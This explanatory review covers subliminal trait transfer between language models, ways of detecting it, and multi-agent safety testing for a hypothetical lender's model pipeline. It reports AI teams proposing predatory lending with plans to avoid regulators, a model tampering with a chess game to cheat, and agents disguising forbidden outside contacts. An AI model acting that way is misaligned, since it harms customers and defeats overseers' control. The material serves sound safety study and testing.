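Student models trained on answers from a teacher without the preference never named either. None of the 11 defences applied to the training data, including having another model paraphrase every answer, reliably stopped the transfer.

However, this text may have been related to the trait. A judge that was given the target trait removed some further answers from a set written by a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom. One offered sympathy with "Oh, love", and another listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, cite later studies that found such traces in similar data and attribute the transfer between models to them. Any model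 that has learned from human text could pick up those associations, whatever its starting weights. Skill at counting letters probably leaves fewer such clues, which would explain why Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer to Nemotron, even though their teacher also answered everyday requests.

The studies by Draganov and Cloud therefore conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues contradict the original claim more directly, because they found that number data can transfer a trait between models that started from different random weights. They trained many students and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When two Pythia models differed in both starting weights and the order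 of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

A shared base isn't necessary for transfer, but it made a very large difference. Occasional effects can also be large even when the median is small, as with one student with different starting weights that gained 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues warn that the strongest transfer between Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found transfer between different bases through numbers, but it was weak.

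A different base model offered less protection when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student's text didn't mention bears, but the teacher still gave the word "bear" a higher probability, and the student learned from those probabilities. In a variant that used only the teacher's likeliest tokens, removing animal names from the training signal left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some remained between copies of the same model. A lender that combines its specialists by on-policy distillation therefore can't check for passed-on traits by reading the text alone.

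Transfer in one direction is also a poor predictor of transfer in the other. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger version up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

### Is it only a product of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. They trained student models on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal, using adapters of different ranks. Transfer was weak at low ranks, stronger at middle ones and weak again at high ones. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer the preferences.

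Feng and colleagues found that part of this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, rank 1 gave the strongest transfer, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in Pythia.

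The claim that the effect needs LoRA is therefore wrong, but Nief and colleagues were right that LoRA makes a large difference with small datasets. The lender will probably use small adapters, so the weak results for full fine-tuning shouldn't reassure it much. However, the trait rates that Feng and colleagues report are not typical, because they chose the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly, excluding learning rates that made the student incoherent.

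More varied data can also increase the risk. High-rank students trained for up to 40 passes on 10,000 lists picked up less of the trait than those trained for two passes on 25,800 different lists. A student may memorise a small set but be more likely to learn whatever produced the data when the set is large. If the lender finds nothing in a writer trained on 5,000 solutions, it can't assume that 500,000 from the same solver would be safe.

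Feng and colleagues also found that penalties that keep a student close to its original weights or behaviour strengthened the transfer in most cases. Other researchers have proposed similar penalties as a defence against emergent misalignment, so a precaution against one problem might make the other worse. Nobody seems to have tested for both problems in the same model.

The evidence better supports the objection about context. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the instruction at the start of a conversation). With a rank-32 adapter, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. A developer who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could easily miss a trait.

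### Related traits, skills and triggers

A student may also acquire a trait that is similar but not identical to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, with 30 possibilities of each kind. They measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers rose. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could make the student's probability of answering "green" rise more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 56.4%, an answer from the same group, such as another shade of green, did.

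The teacher's favourite showed the largest gain in nearly 25% of cases, compared with the one in 30 (about 3%) expected if gains were random. But a test for the exact trait can miss most of the change. In one run, the teacher favoured vermilion, but the student was only about 1.2 times as likely as a comparison student to answer "vermilion", and about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet". These gains are relative, so an answer that was very rare at first can gain a great deal and still be uncommon. All the students in this study had the same base as their teachers.

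If the lender knows its solver plays down fees, it should also check whether the writer plays down penalties, risks or a customer's right to cancel.

Most of this research concerns simple preferences, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none of the other prompts. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating habit.

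The researchers made transfer easier than it would normally be. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text. For the French experiment, the researchers also kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. A student that learned the French rule from text alone needed millions of lists, peaked at 17.0% and finished at 8.5%. Even so, a behaviour that appears only in certain conditions is a serious problem for testing. If the writer played down fees only for customers who mentioned a bereavement, a test without such customers would miss it.

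### Looking for a trait in the data or the model

Reading the data often fails to reveal these traits, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a way to make a model describe what the data contains. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, then in theory, with enough data, that prompt makes the teacher's output more probable than any other prompt does. The paper's method, SALVE, therefore searches for the prompt that best explains the data. It first finds a set of numbers that works like a prompt but can't be read as words. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best explain the data.

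Hu and colleagues tried SALVE on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the right animal. Seven other methods never identified it, and an eighth did so in 7 of 20. SALVE could also find a preference in data that hadn't changed the student under the usual training. This is useful because the same data might affect a student trained differently.

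SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a direct change to its activations instead of a prompt. The lender's solver got its habits from fine-tuning, and there may be no short prompt that describes them. Dubiński and colleagues couldn't find any prompt that reproduced their students' gain in letter counting, so searching for a prompt would probably miss such a skill.

Another approach is to examine the teacher's activations before it generates any training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found strong biases from which simple tools could identify the subject of the training. The lender could compare its solver with the base model in this way, and later its writer. The lender would need the weights of both versions,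 which a commercial supplier may not provide. Finding that a model was trained on loans also wouldn't show whether it had learned to play down fees.

Draganov and colleagues had automated auditors question the student models after training. The auditors sometimes detected that a model had a planted preference, but did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### A procedure for checking a student

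The first step is to extend the record of sources that the lender already keeps for licensing. For each model that wrote training examples, the lender should add the exact version, the base model if known, the system prompt and the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data matters because Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. The record can't help with web pages whose authors are unknown. It can also be wrong about the base model, because suppliers don't always say which models came from the same checkpoint.

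Where possible, the lender should choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's. This greatly reduces transfer through data such as numbers, but gives much less protection if the text contains faint clues to the trait or the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The lender would also lose the practical advantages of a shared base and might face licensing restrictions. If it has to use its own solver as the teacher, the remaining steps matter more.

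Next, the lender should test the teacher for traits and then check the student for the same ones. If it finds any, it should test for related traits too. The tests should cover general topics as well as loans and use the system prompts from both training and service. The lender shouldn't rely on direct questions, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in answers about everyday matters. So the lender should also have the writer produce ordinary letters and count how many omit a fee. These tests can miss traits that nobody thought to look for and traits that depend on an untested trigger.

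Finally, the lender should train a second student on data from an unaltered teacher. The lender would have the solver's base model solve the same problems, then train another copy of the writer on those solutions with the same settings and amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues used this kind of comparison for letter counting. Their comparison student scored 26.6%, close to the original model's 27.3%, which showed that the other student's gain came from the teacher's special training.

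The lender's comparison will be harder to interpret because the base model will make more mistakes than the solver. If the lender keeps only problems that both models solved correctly, the two students will at least learn from equally accurate solutions. The comparison can't reveal a trait that the base model already had, since both students could acquire it, and it doesn't cover influence through messages.

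Chance can hide a real difference too. Suppose the solver's student omits a fee in 3% of letters and the comparison student does so in 1%. With 200 letters from each, the lender would expect about six omissions and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 from each, it would expect about 60 and 20, which chance is very unlikely to explain. Results also vary between training runs. In the French experiment, the rates for three students trained in the same way ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, so the lender should train at least two or three students of each kind. It should repeat the comparison if it later changes the student model or the adapter's rank, or adds much more data.

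## Testing whether a group of safe models is safe

Suppose the lender has tested its solver, critic and writer one at a time, and all three passed. Those tests show how each model behaves on the test inputs. In the group, most of what the writer reads comes from the solver and the critic. Its tests may never have included a case where the figures it receives are correct but another model has already left out a fee.

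### The argument that safety doesn't carry over

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than 40 researchers, sets out the general case and sorts failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the solver and the critic write interest rates in different formats. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, the lender's agent and a customer's agent could each be loyal to its own user and still ruin a negotiation that both users wanted to succeed. In collusion, agents cooperate where they shouldn't, for example if rival lenders' pricing agents worked together to keep interest rates high.

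Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, including private information, feedback loops and the pressures under which developers select agents. They argue that errors tolerable in one model can compound in a network, and that a group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has. They point out that developers still test their systems in isolation.

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, and the logic is hard to dispute. Suppose one agent can read customers' records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but the first can pass one to the second in a single message, and the second can email it out. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states the point formally for agents that are provably safe alone.

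They also prove that no program can predict, for every agent and every input, whether the agent will do something dangerous. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless tool and does something dangerous as soon as the tool finishes. Predicting the danger then requires predicting whether the tool will ever finish, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve that in general. Limits on memory and running time make prediction possible in principle, but nobody knows an efficient method. These proofs concern worst cases, so they don't show that a group of three loan models will fail often, or at all, and the lender can still measure how often it does.

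In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a taxonomy of risks in groups of language models. They call a risk emergent if it arises from the interaction, makes the system less safe or accountable, and can't be observed in tests of one model. Micro-level risks appear among two to five agents, such as a term's meaning drifting over many messages. Meso-level risks appear among dozens or hundreds of agents, and macro-level risks appear when the system's behaviour no longer depends on its original design. They describe the taxonomy as conceptual and leave experiments to future work. Some entries don't fit the definition of emergent risk. For example, sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is listed as a micro-level risk, although it is already known from tests of single models.

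Hammond and colleagues illustrate their categories with real events, earlier studies and some of their own experiments. These examples show that a failure can happen, but researchers have to compare groups with their individual members on the same tasks to find out whether groups are generally less safe.

### Accumulation and interaction

A group can break rules more often than its members simply because it has more members. If ten models each break a rule in 1% of cases, independently of one another, the chance of at least one breach in a run is

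$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Each model is as safe as it was alone, and the lender could have calculated this baseline rate without connecting them. Only a higher rate shows that interaction made things worse. A lower rate would suggest that the models prevented or caught some of each other's breaches.

The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, but models often fail on the same cases. If all ten always failed together, at least one would fail in only 1% of runs, so a group rate of 5% would be evidence of harmful interaction. Whatever the correlation, the baseline can't exceed the sum of the models' individual rates, which is 10% here. The lender can avoid assuming independence by measuring the baseline. To do this, it would give each model its part of the same requests, replace messages from the other models with inputs that a person had checked, and count the requests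 on which at least one model broke a rule.

Few evaluations separate the two effects. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, points out that a failure seen in a group can be mistaken for evidence that the failure depends on interaction. The review covers 44 evaluations and benchmarks, and its list of the field's open problems includes comparisons that isolate interaction.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that groups committed substantially more violations than single agents, and that more than half of the agents committed at least one. Such results are hard to interpret because a group has more opportunities to break rules, and some rules, such as those on which agents may talk to each other, can't apply to an agent working alone. The higher count is a good reason to check groups carefully, but it doesn't show that any agent behaved worse because of the others.

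### Teams that did better business and behaved worse

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The team members differed only in their instructions and tools. All 12 tasks were chosen because the business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

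Shen and colleagues gave a simulated consultancy ten tasks, each based on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. Every client therefore had a profitable option resembling conduct that a regulator had alleged to be unlawful. Managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone couldn't explain a difference between its results and the consultancy's.

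A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on two rubrics, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The business rubric covered problem focus, innovation, actionability, cost savings, speed and value generated. The ethics rubric had eight parts, including non-discrimination and personal freedom. These were adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave, so the ethics score measures how well a proposal meets the developer's own standard.

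In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders wrote software, and a program scored the result. In one task, the software recommended 50 news articles and had to attract as many views as possible without spreading misinformation. The researchers had made misinformation more popular on average than real news. In the other, the software decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest policies missed cases.

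In one consultancy task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers were people with poor credit who paid high rates. In their summary of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target these customers because that would be predatory lending. It proposed financial health programmes instead, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, along with a compliance plan to minimise attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

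The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Refusals explain a small part of the consultancy gap. A refusal earns a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the single agents' lead in ethics fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original 1 to 7 scale. In a team, the willing members stopped emailing the ones that refused and carried on without them. This can make a team much less likely to refuse than its members, even if each agent's own refusal rate stays the same. If each of ten agents would independently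 refuse 80% of the time, and the work goes ahead as long as one is willing, the whole team refuses only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time.

The gap does not seem to be an artifact of the grader, since human raters also scored the teams lower. Crowdworkers rated 74 of the proposals, with instructions to judge what each would do if someone carried it out. They gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the grader gave 0.42 and 0.85. This checks the grader against ordinary moral judgement rather than expert opinion.

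The researchers' explanation, based on reading transcripts, is that the manager split up the task and members tended to leave out anything their instructions didn't mention. Agents doing web searches or financial projections rarely considered ethics, while those with broader roles did raise concerns. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while the teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50 runs.

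Colleagues also did not reply to agents that raised ethical concerns by email, and then left them off later messages. In one news run, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, then asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system itself but still approved the strategy.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the gap between single agents and teams depended only weakly on the organisation's structure. It depended more on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but it stayed about the same in the news task because single agents and teams became more cautious by similar amounts. Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics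 both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

This is better evidence of interaction than a count of violations, because each team submitted one product regardless of how many members it had. It doesn't show how common the problem is. The tasks forced a choice between two goals, so a team that simply worked harder at the business goal would tend to lose points for ethics. The gap could be much smaller on requests without such a conflict.

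### Why teams missed harm that one agent would fix

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. They ran new versions of the sepsis, news and consultancy tasks with five Claude models. In the software tasks, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of \$1,445 or more. To stay within the cost limit, it could treat at most 14 people, half the number with sepsis. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to give up.

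With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts how a team of its copies will do on another.

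Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents did. Members tended to stay within their assigned tasks, even when they saw harm that they would have acted on if working alone. An agent that follows its instructions closely has some reason to do this, and one that rewrote everyone's work without permission would pose a different danger.

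The researchers then tried to restore the single agent's behaviour. Having the coders or the manager review each piece of work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models in the sepsis task. Neither making every coder responsible for safety nor telling coders to refer concerns to the manager worked reliably.

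Two measures worked best together. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. It also wrote a document stating the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work, and gave it to all the coders.

The next table shows the average improvement over the ordinary sepsis team, in percentage points of cases caught. The last column shows the estimated improvement that would remain if the runs had been alike in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

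| Set-up | Improvement | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Those three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage and most of the safety lead's effect, but not for the document's effect. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, which would explain why adding it helped further even when there was already a safety lead.

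The estimates could exaggerate the role of responsibility. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's final score, which might have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The evidence for the remedy is stronger because the researchers changed the teams and measured the results. With both measures, the sepsis teams did about as well as single agents, including those whose prompts stressed safety. The news teams came within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, where the gap shrank to 8 points. In the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding the document raised the team's score further.

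The lender's instructions should therefore assign responsibility for the whole letter as well as for each part. If the critic has overall responsibility, it needs the customer's full file, a written rule that no letter may omit a fee, and permission to change both the solver's figures and the writer's text.

Delegating a task to another model can also itself weaken safeguards. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that delegation made most of the models they tested more likely to carry out harmful requests, though some groups were safer than the single agent.

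### Safety instructions in 16 languages

A written safety rule may not work equally well in every language. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents living in a residential facility, where the story put them under growing pressure to accept coercion. Some or all of the agents got an extra instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The instruction was always in English, whatever language the agents spoke.

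Fukui, a psychiatrist, scored each group with an index of "collective pathology":

$$\text{index} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual content}) - z(\text{protective statements})$$

Here $z$ puts each measure on a common scale. A program searched for keywords to find sexual and protective content, and for text in brackets or between asterisks to find private thoughts. In English, the average index fell from +1.27 when no agent had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to +1.00.

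Japanese-speaking agents with the instruction produced more protective statements. But about 89% of protective statements in Japanese, with or without the instruction, were appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. English-speaking agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a way out. Fukui argues that general calls for harmony let the coercion continue.

In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the index fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, including Dutch, Italian and French. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell in the first stage, so a clean split at that stage was inevitable. With further data, the instruction still lowered the index in the first group, but its average effect in the second was too small to distinguish from zero, so "backfired" is too strong a word for some of those eight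 languages.

The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts. Changes in sexual content and protective statements didn't differ significantly. An agent that privately worries about what is happening isn't obviously behaving worse, and a keyword search can't show whether it resisted. The Japanese result came from an exploratory study with 15 groups in each condition, and it varied by model in a later test. The study also didn't test agents working alone, so the effect may come entirely from how a model handles an English instruction in a Japanese conversation.

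The lender has good reason to test the group in every language it serves, and to judge what the agents do as well as how protective they sound. But it would be wrong to conclude that safety instructions harm its Dutch or Japanese customers.

### One bad member among good ones

None of these experiments shows what happens when one member is worse than the rest. One way to test this would be to put a misaligned specialist into a group of aligned ones, keep everything else the same and count how many of the others change. Nobody seems to have published exactly this test with separately fine-tuned models. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that one misaligned member could corrupt a whole group, but it relies on research about people and reports no such measurement.

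*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers used prompts to give agents ordinary, benevolent or malicious personas, then had them play games in which an agent could gain by acting selfishly and leaving the others worse off. They assessed each agent's traits before and after the games. In three-player games, ordinary agents became more antisocial. One possible reason is that a model's original instructions influence it less as a conversation gets longer.

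In *You Only Align Once* (2026), neutral agents drifted into selfish play even in groups with no bad member, because early failures to cooperate made them pessimistic about each other. An experiment on contagion therefore needs a comparison group of only ordinary agents, playing the same game for just as long.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing each agent with itself. In simulated trade, the odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.42 times as high after it had received one. If the probability were otherwise 10%, that would correspond to an increase to about 14%. This association is modest, and it could also arise if a tense negotiation made both sides behave badly.

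How a message presents bad behaviour probably matters too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in a model's input led to broader misalignment when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but much less when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect appeared only in some models. If the lender's writer produces a misleading letter, passing it to the critic as "a letter to check" may be safer than leaving it in the conversation as an example of how the group writes.

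Larger groups can also switch to a misaligned position. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations whose members all gave aligned answers alone but settled on the opposite position together. A persistent minority could move a population to that position, and the other members kept it after the manipulation stopped. A minority that writes more than its share can have as much influence as a larger one. Committed minorities overturned settled conventions in much the same way.

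A few agents can also influence a group for the better. In *You Only Align Once*, a few agents fine-tuned to cooperate changed how their teammates behaved. They won others over by argument when the whole group voted, and by being reliable partners when agents traded in pairs. Prompting an agent to cooperate worked less well. Fukui's English groups may show a similar effect. Giving the safety instruction to two of ten agents produced 38% of the improvement from giving it to all ten, although with so few groups this could be chance.

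A group can also protect itself by ignoring a bad member. In Anthropic's scout test, Mythos 5 could do this because it had other reports to compare with the liar's. But the consultancy teams excluded the agents that raised ethical concerns. Whether a group shuts out a harmful member or a conscientious one may depend on the majority's existing goals and on whether the group has independent facts to check claims against.

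For the same reason, the lender should choose its safety lead carefully. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams. A misaligned lead with permission to change any file could do more damage than a misaligned coder, and a lead that shares the writer's blind spot would give false reassurance.

### From copies of one model to models tuned apart

In the main experiments by Shen, Srinivasan and their colleagues, each team consisted of copies of one model. This is a strength of the design, because a gap between the team and the single agent can't come from a weaker member. It also leaves some doubt about whether the results apply to a group such as the lender's, whose members have different training.

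Problems that come from dividing the work should carry over to other models. If the solver never sees the letter, it can't notice that a fee is missing, whatever its weights. Having a lead see the whole letter should help for the same reason. The size of the effect won't carry over, since the sepsis gap varied from about 1 to 59 points even among one developer's models.

A group of separately fine-tuned models could be safer or less safe than a group of copies of one model. A critic trained on people's corrections might point out problems more readily than a general model with the word "critic" in its prompt. Models built on different base models are also less likely to miss the same problem. But fine-tuning may have made a specialist less likely to refuse harmful requests, and training on a narrow task can occasionally cause emergent misalignment. Models tuned separately may also misinterpret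 each other's warnings.

A group that mixes models from different companies may not have a common standard. Shen and colleagues graded Claude models against Claude's constitution and built a separate rubric for OpenAI's models from that company's published specification. A lender that combines models from both companies has to write its own rules and grade each model, and the group as a whole, against them.

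### A test plan

The lender should first test each member alone, with the prompts and tools it will have in service. The test requests should include loans where harm is visible only in the finished letter, such as a letter that states the right interest rate but omits a fee. Someone has to define in advance what counts as a breach for each member, so that the same rules apply later to the group.

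The next step is to test every pair that will exchange messages, and then the whole group. The invented figures below show how to read the results. The last column shows the values expected if the members fail independently.

| Models tested | Requests with a breach | Expected from accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1% | |
| Critic | 1% | |
| Writer | 2% | |
| Solver and critic | 2% | 2.0% |
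| Critic and writer | 3% | 3.0% |
| Solver and writer | 9% | 3.0% |
| All three | 10% | 4.0% |

Here the problem arises between the solver and the writer, and the critic isn't catching it. If every pair had matched its baseline and only the full group had exceeded its own, the lender would instead examine how it divides the work and who is responsible for the result. A group of ten has 45 possible pairs, so tests of larger groups may have to cover only the pairs that handle money or customers' data.

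Small tests can't establish much. *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a pilot study in which agents looked after the survivors of a plane crash. The single agent was bossy and the team was erratic, but the researchers ran each only three times and couldn't rule out chance or a flaw in the set-up. The lender would need about 300 requests in each condition to distinguish a breach rate of 10% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence, and about 6,700 to distinguish 5% from 4%.

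*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole group in a sandbox, configured as it will be in service, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop and spread. The lender should also give the same requests to a single general model, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that stresses safety. If the group does worse than the single model does with either prompt, the lender can add a safety lead and a safety document and repeat the test.

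The last step is to replace one member. The lender should first swap in another sound writer, tuned separately from the one in service. If breaches rise, the group's safety depended on habits that the old writer shared with its partners. The lender should then swap in a writer fine-tuned in the sandbox on letters that hide fees, and score every member's own output as well as the final letter. If the critic restores the missing fees, the group has corrected the bad writer's output. If misleading letters get through but the solver and critic behave as before, the bad writer has affected the letters but not the other members. If the solver starts leaving fees out of its workings, the bad behaviour has spread.

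The lender should then put the sound writer back without clearing the other models' memories, and check whether they recover. It should repeat the exercise with a bad solver and a bad critic, since a group may catch one but not the other. Whenever it retrains a member, it should rerun at least the whole-group test, even if the new version passes every test alone, because the other models will read different messages.

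## Monitoring groups of models in use

The lender's tests before release take a few hours, but the group may then work for months, and some changes take that long to appear. If a harmful habit has a 1% chance of forming on any given day, a one-day test will almost certainly miss it, yet it has a 26% chance of forming within 30 days. The models' memory files also grow, so after a few weeks each model is reading text that didn't exist during the tests. The group may also interact with models the lender didn't choose. A customer may have her own AI assistant write to the lender, and the assistant's developer can change its model without telling the lender.

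Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), at the company Emergence, compare most tests of agents to exams, with a single task, a clean environment and a score within hours. They argue that behavioural drift and mutual influence between models from different families emerge only over time.

### Sixteen days in a simulated town

Emergence runs simulated worlds in which agents hold jobs, earn money, vote and keep memories. For Emergence World 2, published in September 2026, it set up eight worlds with ten agents each and planned to run them for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed models from different companies. The researchers then introduced phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from each other without checking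 it and voted to "kill" another agent. The article counts seven worlds, probably leaving out the mixed one.

Within days, agents in several worlds were writing messages that outsiders struggled to follow. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports the peak share of these opaque messages. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, which draws on Emergence's full report, gives lower shares that probably cover the whole run.

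| World | Highest share, from La Nación | Share from The Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | nearly 55% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | nearly 50% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | over 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | not given |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | almost always below 5% | not given |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | almost always below 5% | not given |
| Grok 4.3 | not given (world died out on day 4) | not given |
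| Mixed models | not given | not given |

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) described up to half the messages as unintelligible to humans. According to The Insider, however, other language models made that judgement by estimating whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. A grading model might find a related model's jargon easier to follow, which could affect the models' ranking. Each model also had only one world, so a second run might rank them differently.

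Emergence ran, analysed and publicised the experiment, and it also promotes its own remedy, which would make agents prove mathematically that an action is safe before taking it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that the work had not been peer reviewed and that Emergence hadn't released the full transcripts. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the findings about language.

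SmarterArticles also argues that the agents were compressing ordinary language, not writing in code. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agents used "cold" for checks by someone with no stake in the result, so the phrase meant that the paper had survived three independent reviews. Emergence had given the agents reputations they could lose, which would encourage them to develop words for trust. The Insider reports that the researchers don't consider shared jargon evidence of deliberate concealment.

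Emergence also claims to have found concealment. Its executive chair, Satya Nitta, told La Nación that agents in the Claude world kept trying to contact the outside after the researchers forbade it, and disguised their messages about it. If so, a monitor that searched only for forbidden words could have missed those messages.

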